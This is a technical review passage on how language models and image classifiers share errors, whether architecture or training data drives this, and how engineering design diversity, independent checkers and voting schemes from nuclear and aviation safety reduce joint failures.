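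These measures also predict how well one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether the free-form answers of 39 others were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. The correlation averaged 0.84, and the link held for every judge after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67 percent of those from the stronger Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. Garg and colleagues found that judges generally overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would make the same mistake.

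### Results from 2026

Many models that have nothing else in common can choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models ten sets of test questions, with five attempts at each question. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one was wrong. To allow for plausible wrong options, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match, and took that rate as the chance level.

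For example, if two models each err 40 percent of the time and fail independently, both would be wrong in 0.16/0.64 = 25 percent of the cases in which at least one is wrong. If half of all wrong answers from other pairs match, the expected rate of matching wrong answers is 12.5 percent. A measured rate of 25 percent would then give a corrected score of 0.125/0.875, or about 0.14, close to the typical value that Tieman and Markou found.

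The researchers also tested whether unrelated writing samples could predict which models would fail together. Each model answered 100 open-ended prompts several times, and the researchers used a compression program to measure how much two models' texts had in common. Two texts share patterns if they take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The researchers then shuffled the characters to find how much of the result came only from how often each character occurred, and subtracted that part.

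Model pairs with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167 on a score for shared wrong answers, compared with 0.086 for the least similar pairs. A standard measure of similarity in meaning showed almost no difference between its two extremes (0.141 and 0.139). The correlation between writing patterns and shared errors was modest (−0.22 after controlling for accuracy and meaning), but it had the same sign on all ten tests. Even the least similar pairs shared errors more often than chance predicts. Writing patterns may come from a model's parameters, later training or settings, so this result does not identify architecture as the cause.

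Newer models also tend to choose the same wrong options in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best model's 90.5 percent. Generated code shows a similar gap between how often at least one model is right and how often a vote selects the right answer.

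A model's confidence may not reveal shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three from Anthropic's Claude family, on 46 difficult science questions. All four missed six of the questions, and the models gave consistent answers when asked repeatedly, even where they shared a wrong answer. With so few questions, this is only suggestive evidence that models from different companies share confident errors.

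Ali found much less structure in the errors of 24 models. When he required models to answer a question correctly with the options in every order, only a marginal excess of structure remained, and he traced it to one small model and two pairs of near-duplicates. His method compares how questions vary together across models, which removes each question's average difficulty, so a question that nearly every model misses has little effect on the result. His result shows that the models did not fall into groups with different gaps in knowledge, but it is consistent with a common set of hard questions, which the other studies found.

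### Why existing models can't separate the causes

None of these comparisons can show how much architecture contributes to shared errors, because existing models that differ in architecture usually differ in training recipe too. Models that share an architecture often also share a developer and release date, and models released in 2023 and 2026 were trained on different web pages. Regression can separate the effects of two features only if they vary separately in the data, which they seldom do in commercial models.

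It is harder to separate the effects of architecture and model family when few models have an unusual architecture. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) tried to recognise a model's family from its response to a repeated piece of text. Each of the 19 models most resembled another with the same type of architecture. But the four recurrent models came from only two families, Mamba and RWKV, so their resemblance might reflect those families instead of recurrence in general. A hybrid of Mamba and attention could have helped distinguish these explanations, but it failed to load.

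An experiment can separate the effects of architecture and data on shared errors by training two architectures on the same text, and one architecture on two different texts. The baseline is one architecture trained twice on the same text from different random starting values. The drop in shared errors from the baseline measures the effect of architecture in the first pair and the effect of data in the second. If the two architectures share almost as many errors as the two baseline runs, using a new architecture gives little more protection than retraining the old one.

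### Image classifiers with the same training data

Researchers first ran such comparisons on image-recognition systems, which cost far less to train than language models. Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test images were ordinary photographs and three kinds of altered image: line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. People also classified the same images.

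The highest error consistency on line drawings was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. Error consistency was higher on average within a family of networks than between families, but it was high everywhere. Even CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections modelled on the primate visual system, had an error consistency of 0.711 with an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures with mixed shapes and textures.

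On those pictures, two people had an average consistency of 0.331, and a person and ResNet-50 had one of 0.068. The formula for joint failures shows what such values mean for redundancy. If every participant failed on 20 percent of images, participants with these values would fail together as follows:

| Error consistency | Example of a pair with this value | Both fail, if each fails on 20% |
|---|---|---|
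| 0.793 | DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 | 16.7% |
| 0.711 | CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 15.4% |
| 0.331 | Two people | 9.3% |
| 0.068 | A person and ResNet-50 | 5.1% |
| 0 | Independent failures | 4.0% |

Networks with different designs still shared most of their failures, while a network and a person failed nearly independently. A person differs from a network in both design and experience, so this comparison doesn't identify which difference made their failures nearly independent. Most of the networks also used the same basic operation, convolution, and all of them learned from the same photographs. The experiment shows that these changes of architecture did little to make failures independent when the training data stayed the same, but it didn't test the effect of using different data.

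Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, did both. They trained or collected 82 image models and compared each with a single reference model, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To keep accuracy from distorting the results, they mostly used models that scored between 74 and 78 percent. They arranged the models by how much their training differed from that of the reference model:

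1. the same model with different random starting values
2. the same architecture with different training settings (51 models)
3. a different architecture with the same data and training objective (17 models, including a transformer for images)
4. a different training objective on the same data (2 models)
5. different and usually much larger data (12 models)

At each step, the share of images that exactly one of the two models got right increased. Changing the architecture therefore had a larger effect than changing the random values or settings, but a smaller one than changing the objective or the data. The fifth group does not isolate the effect of data, because the models that differed most from the reference had both new data and a new objective. The comparison for the objective also included only two models.

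The ResNet-50 classified 76.5 percent of images correctly, and ALIGN, which had learned to match pictures with text from the web instead of predicting ImageNet's labels, classified 75.5 percent correctly. Combining them gave an accuracy of 83.4 percent, which removed about 29 percent of the ResNet-50's errors. The combination used the two models' confidences instead of a majority vote, so either model could determine the answer on the images it classified best.

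This worked because the models had different strengths. CLIP, another model trained on pictures and captions, did better on man-made objects, while the ResNet-50 did better on natural ones. Models with a different architecture were also more confident and correct on some images, but those images did not fall into recognisable categories. In this experiment, changing the training data gave a model a different area of competence, which changing the architecture did not.

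Adding less accurate models could also help. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a model that was 82.9 percent accurate and reached 86.7 percent by adding only models that scored no more than 77.4 percent. In the experiments with generated code, weak models outvoted a strong one. The image models avoided this because their training differed more and because a model had less influence on the result when it was unsure.

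Faghih and colleagues trained ten architectures on one aerial scene and found that they still shared many errors, which agrees with the first three steps of this series. It is less clear how far the fifth step applies to language. Developers of image models could move from ImageNet to a separate collection of web pictures, but most developers of language models already draw on the web and have no second source of comparable size.

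### State-space models and transformers

For language models, Goel and colleagues made a small comparison across both architecture and developer. They took Falcon3 Mamba, a state-space model with about 7 billion parameters, and Falcon3 7B, a transformer from the same developer. They compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, both transformers, and kept all the models within 5 points of the Mamba model's accuracy. The table gives CAPA values for the models before and after training to follow instructions:

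| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

Before instruction training, the two Falcon models had the most similar errors despite their different architectures. Goel and colleagues concluded that architecture may matter less than training data and later tuning, and that switching to designs such as Mamba may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

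The same figures can also be read more favourably. Replacing the Falcon transformer with Falcon Mamba lowered the similarity to Llama and Mistral by 55 to 63 percent in all four comparisons. After instruction training, transformers from different developers were more alike than the two Falcon models. Suppose two models each fail on 20 percent of yes-or-no questions. If they failed independently, they would fail together on 4 percent. With a similarity of 0.173 they would fail together on 6.8 percent, and with 0.067 on 5.1 percent. In this example, the change of architecture removes more than half of the excess joint failures.

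Both interpretations depend on a single state-space model. Goel and colleagues treated the two Falcon models as one family but did not control what text each was trained on, so differences in data may explain some of the gap. CAPA also rises with confidence, which may explain part of the increase after instruction training. The comparison gives no reason to expect a new architecture to fail independently, but it doesn't show that architecture is unimportant.

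Some errors depend strongly on architecture. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested matched pairs of Pythia models, which are transformers, and Mamba models, both of which had learned from the same public collection of text, the Pile. The researchers put a false statement into a short text and checked whether each model repeated it. Averaged over four pairs of models, the results depended on where in the text the false line stood:

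| Position of the false line | Pythia repeats it | Mamba repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 94.1% | 59.5% |
| Middle | 95.5% | 47.3% |
| End | 98.2% | 63.7% |

The gap was wider in longer texts. The largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion parameters, repeated the false fact 93.7 percent of the time in 9-line texts and 76.3 percent in 31-line texts. Mamba models also repeated false claims about capitals and planets more often (67 percent of the time) than false claims about the authors of books (35 percent).

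A system that stops when its two models disagree would benefit from such a pair. With the false line in the middle, the transformer and the Mamba model would respond differently on at least 48 percent of the items. In a vote with two transformers, the Mamba model would usually lose. The result doesn't make Mamba more reliable than the transformer, because a model that ignores a line in a document is wrong to do so if the line is true and the model's memory is wrong. The architectures err in different directions here, so combining them helps detect a conflict but doesn't show which model to believe.

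The designs also differ in how easily they learn to copy text. *Repeat After Me* (2024) found that Mamba needed about 10 times as many examples as a transformer to learn to copy short strings, and the LSTM, an older recurrent design, needed about 100 times as many. The gap between Mamba and the transformer was larger for longer strings. These results fit the memory limits that Merrill and colleagues demonstrated, but they concern a narrow task rather than general knowledge.

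For ordinary text, the closest match to the experiment that could separate the causes used much smaller models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) trained a Pythia transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model from scratch on the same collection of web text. The models had 130 to 169 million parameters and used the same tokenizer, and the study trained each design six times with different random seeds. It reported that the models' behaviour passed through consistent phases during training across architectures, training data and scales. This result makes a large effect of architecture less likely but doesn't measure it, because models can pass through the same phases and still give different wrong answers.

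### Similar insides and similar errors

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) compared the internal representations of four transformers and one Mamba model. For each input, it identified the other inputs that one model represents most similarly, then measured how often a second model had the same neighbours. At the final layer, pairs of transformers matched 38.8 percent of the time on one set of inputs and 47.4 percent on another. Pairs that included Mamba matched 23.0 and 30.6 percent of the time, and even the weakest of these pairs matched at least 35 times as often as chance. Three quarters of the way through the models' layers, the two groups of pairs matched at almost the same rate.

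*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to compare a state-space model with a transformer. Only 0.02 percent of the features diverged. The divergence appeared mainly at grammatical and structural boundaries, broadly where Li and Merrill found that a transformer predicted closing brackets better than a hybrid. The researchers concluded that the statistical structure of the training data limits which concepts either kind of model forms.

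These comparisons suggest that Mamba and the transformers organise the same text in similar ways, which could lead models of different architectures to share false beliefs. But the comparisons don't measure errors. Two models could represent a question in nearly the same way and still choose different answers because their last layers differ, and the last layer is where Mamba and the transformers diverged most. Goel and colleagues measured answers instead of internal activity partly because internal comparisons are noisier and harder to interpret.

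None of the language experiments described here trained full-sized models of different architectures on identical text and then counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. The comparison of the Allen Institute for AI's transformer and hybrid comes close, since the two models share nearly all their data and training recipe, but Li and Merrill compared the probabilities each model gave to the next word rather than shared errors. In the graph-puzzle study, the diffusion model had the same training data as the models it was compared with, but the researchers measured how fast each learned. So there is no estimate for full-sized language models of how many shared errors come from architecture and how many from data.

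Measuring the errors would be easier than training the models. The Hugging Face leaderboard has about 12,000 questions, enough to distinguish joint failure rates of 6.8 and 5.1 percent with little doubt. Training is expensive because each combination of architecture and data needs several runs to show how much results vary by chance. The study of Pythia, Mamba and RWKV used 18 runs for three architectures and one collection of text, with models several hundred times smaller than the largest on the leaderboards.

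## Building diversity in on purpose

After their experiment, Knight and Leveson suggested that engineers find out how versions tend to fail together and design against it, instead of relying on chance for separate teams to make different mistakes. Engineers who knew about the circumcircle mistake, for example, could require one version to find the smallest circle by numerical search, which never uses the circumcircle. Engineers rarely know the likely mistakes this precisely before the versions exist, but they can still require the versions to differ in ways that seem likely to make them fail differently. Developers of AI models can do the same.

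### Requiring different methods

Forced diversity helps most when different inputs are hard for different methods, but a manager can't measure that before the project starts. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) asked what the manager can still count on if the same inputs turn out to be hard for all the methods.

Their answer concerns a pair of versions that fails only when both fail, as in a reactor shutdown system. Suppose the project sets a maximum failure rate, and methods A and B have probabilities qA and qB of producing a version that exceeds it. A pair with one version from each method never fails more often than its better version, so it can exceed the limit only if both versions do. If the two developments don't affect each other, the probability of this is at most qA × qB. The probabilities can be multiplied because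 they describe the outcomes of separate projects, not failures on the same input.

Suppose that A's versions exceed the limit 4 percent of the time and B's 40 percent, and that the manager doesn't know which method is better:

| How the teams get their methods | Chance that both versions exceed the limit |
|---|---|
| The manager requires one version by each method | 1.6% |
| Each team tosses a coin | 4.8% |
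| Each team picks A 70 percent of the time | 2.2% |
| Each team picks A 90 percent of the time | 0.6% |
| Both teams use A | 0.16% |
| Both teams use B | 16% |

Free choice beats forced diversity only if each team picks the better method with a probability above 1/(1 + √(qA/qB)), which is 76 percent in this example. If teams choose by coin toss, free choice never beats forced diversity. The decision is harder for a manager with strong evidence that A is better. Two A versions have a lower worst-case failure probability, but a B version might fail on different inputs from an A version, and the mixed pair would then do better than its worst case.

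The proof requires that each version can do the job alone and that the two teams work independently once the requirements are set. For a majority vote, even the simpler claim that three versions are more likely than one to meet the limit holds only if each version has less than a 50 percent chance of exceeding it. Popov and colleagues leave voting systems to more complex models.

Contest programs for a mathematical problem called Factovisors illustrate the result. Among programs that failed on no more than 1 input in 100, 45 of the 217 written in C had faults, as did 3 of the 29 written in Pascal. Random pairs failed together on at least one input 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for pairs of one C and one Pascal program. The gain came from including a Pascal program, which was less likely to be faulty, in every pair. Two faulty programs were less likely to have no failing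 inputs in common when their languages differed (24 percent) than when they were paired at random (40 percent), so mixing languages did not make the faults more different. These percentages are rough because only three Pascal programs were faulty.

The benefit of a pair also depends on how long it must run. In Knight and Leveson's data, an average pair with one program from each university was 64 times less likely than an average single program to fail on one input. Over 10,000 inputs, the pair was about 10 times less likely to fail at least once, and over an unlimited run only 3.5 times less likely. When a system must never fail in its lifetime, the chance of getting fault-free versions matters most. To be 90 percent sure that at least one of two versions is fault-free, a project needs a 68 percent chance for each. For a majority vote among three, each version needs an 80 percent chance.

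### Different information as well as different code

Versions written by different methods still receive the same inputs and usually follow the same specification. Functional diversity varies both. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes how the nuclear industry commonly builds protection channels that monitor different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow rate. If a reactor loses coolant, one channel can react to the falling pressure and another to the rising temperature. Each channel needs its own detailed specification, so a wrong threshold in one does not carry over to the other. The channels also receive different data about the same event, so when one gets a reading that is hard to handle, the other may not.

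Salako and Strigini define versions broadly enough to include such designs, whose sensors and actuators (the devices that carry out commands) may work on different physical principles. Their theorems therefore apply to functional diversity as well as to separately written code.

Diversity does not protect the parts of a system that its channels share. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for rejecting false spikes in the readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. The algorithm had no diverse backup. Littlewood and Rushby use the case to show that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system that is diverse elsewhere.

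### One complex channel and one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby, of City University London and SRI International, propose pairing a complex channel with a simple one. They based this on the Sizewell B reactor, which has a primary protection system of about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler, hardwired secondary system. Nobody could plausibly claim that the primary system is free of faults, but the secondary system might be, and an assessor can estimate the probability that it is.

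Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, since either channel can shut the reactor down.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
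3. Whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact about B, the same for every demand. A's failure on one demand says nothing about it, so the two probabilities multiply:

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

The third step isn't valid for two ordinary channels, because A's failure suggests that the demand is hard, and B is more likely to fail on a hard demand. Asking whether B can ever fail, instead of whether it fails on this demand, removes the difficulty function from the calculation.

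Assessors never know pA and pB exactly, and their doubts about the two can be linked. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such shared doubts in a separate probability C and assume that the system fails whenever a common cause is present. With the assessors' estimates PA and PB, the bound becomes approximately:

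P(system fails) ≤ C + PA × PB

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for PA and 1 in 100 for PB. The bound is then 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or 1 failure in 50,000 demands. That is 50 times better than channel A alone, and assessors need to be only 99 percent sure that the simple channel has no faults. Better channels would add little. If both estimates fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. UK regulators recommend 1 in 100,000 as the lowest figure a nuclear assessment should claim for common causes.

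A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim that the channel is perfect, and the channel must then be replaced. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". Adding a second channel also increases the risk of false alarms, because either channel can shut the system down when nothing is wrong. If a simple channel often raises false alarms, it may cost more than it saves.

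A simple channel can also inherit the main system's mistakes. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their supply tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for moving fuel between tanks and used the one rated healthier, but that one could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same wrong idea about how to judge a computer's health. They advise monitoring properties that directly affect safety, such as how fuel is distributed among the tanks.

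### Checkers that nobody trained

For AI models, the closest equivalent of the simple channel is a hand-written checker of a narrow, exactly defined property. A second language model can't take this role because it fails on some inputs. Its probability of imperfection is therefore 1, and the bound equals the first model's own failure rate.

The formal checker in the Galápagos study caught faulty variants that the projects' own tests had passed. But it ran out of time or memory on others, so a strict checker can also reject correct work.

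Ordinary tests are a weaker checker, but they still pick out a correct answer far better than a vote does. In the bug-fixing experiment by Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues, ten models' suggestions, filtered by tests, repaired nearly twice as many bugs as the best model did alone. Checking works only for properties that somebody can state exactly. A program can check that a trade stays within a spending limit, but nobody has an exact rule for whether legal advice is sound.

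### Choosing partners by their errors

Where no exact checker exists, developers can measure which models fail on the same inputs and combine those that overlap least. Fumio Machida of the University of Tsukuba measured such overlaps for image classifiers. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, trained different kinds of model on the same pictures:

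- a convolutional network
- a "dense" network without image filters
- a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees
- a support vector machine, which separates the classes with the widest possible margin

The convolutional network misclassified 130 of 2,520 photographs of Belgian traffic signs. The table shows how well each of the other models would work as its partner in a system that stops when the two disagree. The last two columns are calculated from Machida's published error rates.

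| Partner | Partner's own errors | Both wrong | One right, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 247 | 106 | 165 |
| Support vector machine | 294 | 93 | 238 |
| Random forest | 373 | 114 | 275 |

The support vector machine was less accurate than the dense network but shared fewer of the convolutional network's errors, so pairing it with the convolutional network caught 13 more errors. This pairing also made the system stop 73 more times. A difference of 13 errors is small enough to be partly chance, so a developer who picks the best pair should confirm the choice on fresh data.

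Shared errors matter most on dangerous inputs. The dense network made nearly twice as many errors overall as the convolutional network, but it missed none of the 45 stop signs, while the convolutional network missed 3. For generated code, Campos and colleagues found that GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair they tested, but the two still failed together more often than expected by chance.

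### When a weaker partner helps a vote

Detecting errors is easier than outvoting them. If models A and B are both right or both wrong, a third model, C, cannot change the result of a majority vote. It matters only on the inputs that split the other two:

P(vote fails) = P(A and B both fail) + P(exactly one of them fails, and C fails)

C's overall accuracy doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose that A and B each fail on 5 percent of inputs and fail together on 3 percent, so that they split on 4 percent. The table compares five candidates for the third place:

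| Third model | Fails overall | Fails on the split inputs | Vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the others and similar to them | 5% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Weaker and somewhat different | 8% | 25% | 4.0% |
| Much weaker but independent | 15% | 15% | 3.6% |
| Much weaker and misled by the same inputs | 15% | 60% | 5.4% |
| Always wrong | 100% | 100% | 7.0% |

The best choice for C can be a model that fails three times as often as A and B, while a model as accurate as they are can be the worst of the reasonable choices. When A and B are equally accurate, the vote beats either one alone as long as C is wrong on less than half of the inputs where they split. The requirement is much stricter when A and B are unequal. If A fails on 2 percent of inputs, B on 12 percent and both on 1 percent, they split on 12 percent. A is right on eleven twelfths of those, so the vote beats A alone only if C is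 right on more than that, or about 92 percent of the split inputs.

Machida's figures show that the votes fall short of this condition. The first two rows of the next table cover 10,000 handwritten digits, and the last covers the traffic signs. The second group combines the dense network with two convolutional networks of different depths. A vote counts as wrong when at least two models are wrong.

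| Models voting | Best model alone wrong | Vote wrong | All three wrong | Models split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: convolutional network, random forest, support vector machine | 109 | 193 | 66 | 373 |
| Digits: three neural networks | 89 | 90 | 29 | 205 |
| Signs: convolutional network, random forest, support vector machine | 130 | 230 | 86 | 395 |

In the first row, the two weaker models corrected the convolutional network on 20 digits and outvoted it on 104 that it had right. If the three had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong on only about 15 digits. In the second row, the two convolutional networks disagreed on 106 digits. The better of them was wrong on 43 of these and the dense network on 44, so the vote made one more error than the better network alone.

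The last two columns show why Machida recommends diverse models mainly for detecting errors. A system that stopped whenever the three neural networks disagreed would let through at most 29 wrong digits instead of 89, but it would stop at least 205 times.

Weighted votes are less exposed to bad partners, which is how Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues could improve a strong image model by adding weaker ones.

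### Combining a transformer with other designs

Afrin and Machida (2024), in *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, tested mixed architectures directly. They combined transformers for images with convolutional networks on two sets of 10,000 test pictures, one with 10 classes (CIFAR-10) and one with 100 (CIFAR-100). The best group joined a transformer called ViT with two convolutional networks, BiT and ResNet:

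| Wrong out of 10,000 | ViT | BiT | ResNet | Best group of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 131 | 326 | 279 | 133 |
| CIFAR-100 | 825 | 1,201 | 1,704 | 627 |

On CIFAR-100, the harder set, the group made 24 percent fewer errors than ViT. On CIFAR-10 it made two more, although the paper's introduction reports an improvement on both. ViT was so far ahead of the other models on CIFAR-10 that they outvoted its right answers about as often as they corrected its wrong ones. The gain on CIFAR-100 can't be credited to architecture alone, because ViT was also pretrained on more images than ResNet.

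ViT took about twice as long per image as the convolutional networks, so Afrin and Machida adapted the recovery block. The two convolutional networks run first, and ViT runs only if they disagree. If the system then takes a majority of all three outputs, the results are the same as in a full vote, because two models that agree already form a majority. This responded faster than running all three models on every image.

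### Giving each model different inputs

Machida's original proposal, *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019), treats the input as a second source of diversity. A car with two cameras at different angles gets two pictures of the same scene, and a model that misreads one may read the other correctly.

The proposal includes formulas for pairs that fail only when both answers are wrong. As an illustration, suppose that each model errs on 20 percent of inputs, that two models share half their errors, and that a model wrong about one of two pictures has a 40 percent chance of being wrong about the other. Two models looking at the same picture are both wrong 10 percent of the time, and one model looking at both pictures is wrong twice 8 percent of the time. Two models with a different picture each are both wrong 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent if their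 errors were independent. A working system would still need some way to tell which answer is right.

Altering a single picture is a cheaper alternative to adding a second camera. Machida ran one convolutional network on the original image of each digit and on shifted, rotated and noisy copies. The network misread 109 of the originals and all four versions of 43 digits, but its four answers differed on about 9 percent of the digits. With traffic signs, the answers differed on 31 percent. The network misread 3 stop signs in every version and gave differing answers on 29 of the other 42. The method needs no extra training, but it can't supply information that the original picture lacks.

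Training the models on different data can help more. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues paired ResNet-50 with ALIGN, which was trained on web data, and removed about 29 percent of the ResNet's errors. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) applies the N-version approach to self-driving cars, where unfamiliar scenes, temporary hardware faults and deliberate attacks can all cause wrong outputs.

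### Training models to make different errors

Developers who train several models together can aim for different errors directly. Negative correlation learning, which Yong Liu and Xin Yao proposed in the 1990s, does this for models whose numerical answers a system averages. It uses an identity that holds for every input:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

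Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models answer 9, 10 and 14. Their squared errors are 1, 0 and 16, an average of 5.67. The average of the three answers is 11, and their squared distances from it are 4, 1 and 9, an average of 4.67. The difference between 5.67 and 4.67 is 1, which is the squared error of the averaged answer. For a given average squared error among the models, the averaged answer is more accurate when their answers are more spread out.

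Ordinary training lowers each member's own error. Negative correlation learning also rewards a member for moving away from the group. If member i answers fᵢ, the group's average is f̄ and the target is y, the member tries to minimise:

(fᵢ − y)² − λ(fᵢ − f̄)²

When λ is 0, the members train separately. When λ is 1, the average of the members' scores equals the squared error of the group's answer, so training improves only that answer, and a member may be poor on its own. Values in between balance each member's accuracy against the group's diversity.

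In Salako and Strigini's terms, the method deliberately links developments in a way that pushes the versions apart instead of together. It requires someone to train all the members at once, which rival companies are unlikely to allow. It also can't correct errors in the training data. If the data give 12 where the truth is 10, the method still pulls the average towards 12. The identity does not hold for majority votes on categories, where pushing members apart can turn right answers into wrong ones.

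### What the extra versions cost

Alternative architectures are often less mature. Falcon-mamba-7b, the only state-space model in the study of paired programs, wrote almost no working programs. A model like that resembles the last candidate in the table of third models, because the vote would succeed only when both other models are right. Better development would reduce the problem, but a company that divides its budget among several architectures has less to spend on each.

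Machida notes that preparing and maintaining different versions of a machine-learning model is often very expensive. Popov and colleagues describe an added financial risk for buyers. Regulators may require every version to pass its acceptance checks, so if each has a 5 percent chance of failing, a two-version project has nearly a 10 percent chance of a setback. This makes the project more likely to run late, even though the pair is safer in service.

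Using several models also requires a way to resolve their disagreements. Machida's first group of three models disagreed on 3.7 percent of the digits. At that rate, a service handling a million such inputs a day would have to pass about 37,000 of them to people or a slower system, and the best model would have been right on most of them.

A project that can't afford a second version can apply different checks to a single one. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the theory of difficulty functions to methods of finding faults. Suppose that testing misses 10 percent of one kind of fault and 70 percent of another, that code review has the opposite pattern, and that the two kinds are equally common. Each method misses 40 percent of faults overall. Two rounds of testing miss 25 percent, while testing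 followed by review misses 7 percent, less than the 16 percent expected if the two checks were independent. Littlewood and colleagues consider better-than-independent results more plausible for checks than for separately written programs, and a team can estimate them by recording which known faults each check finds.
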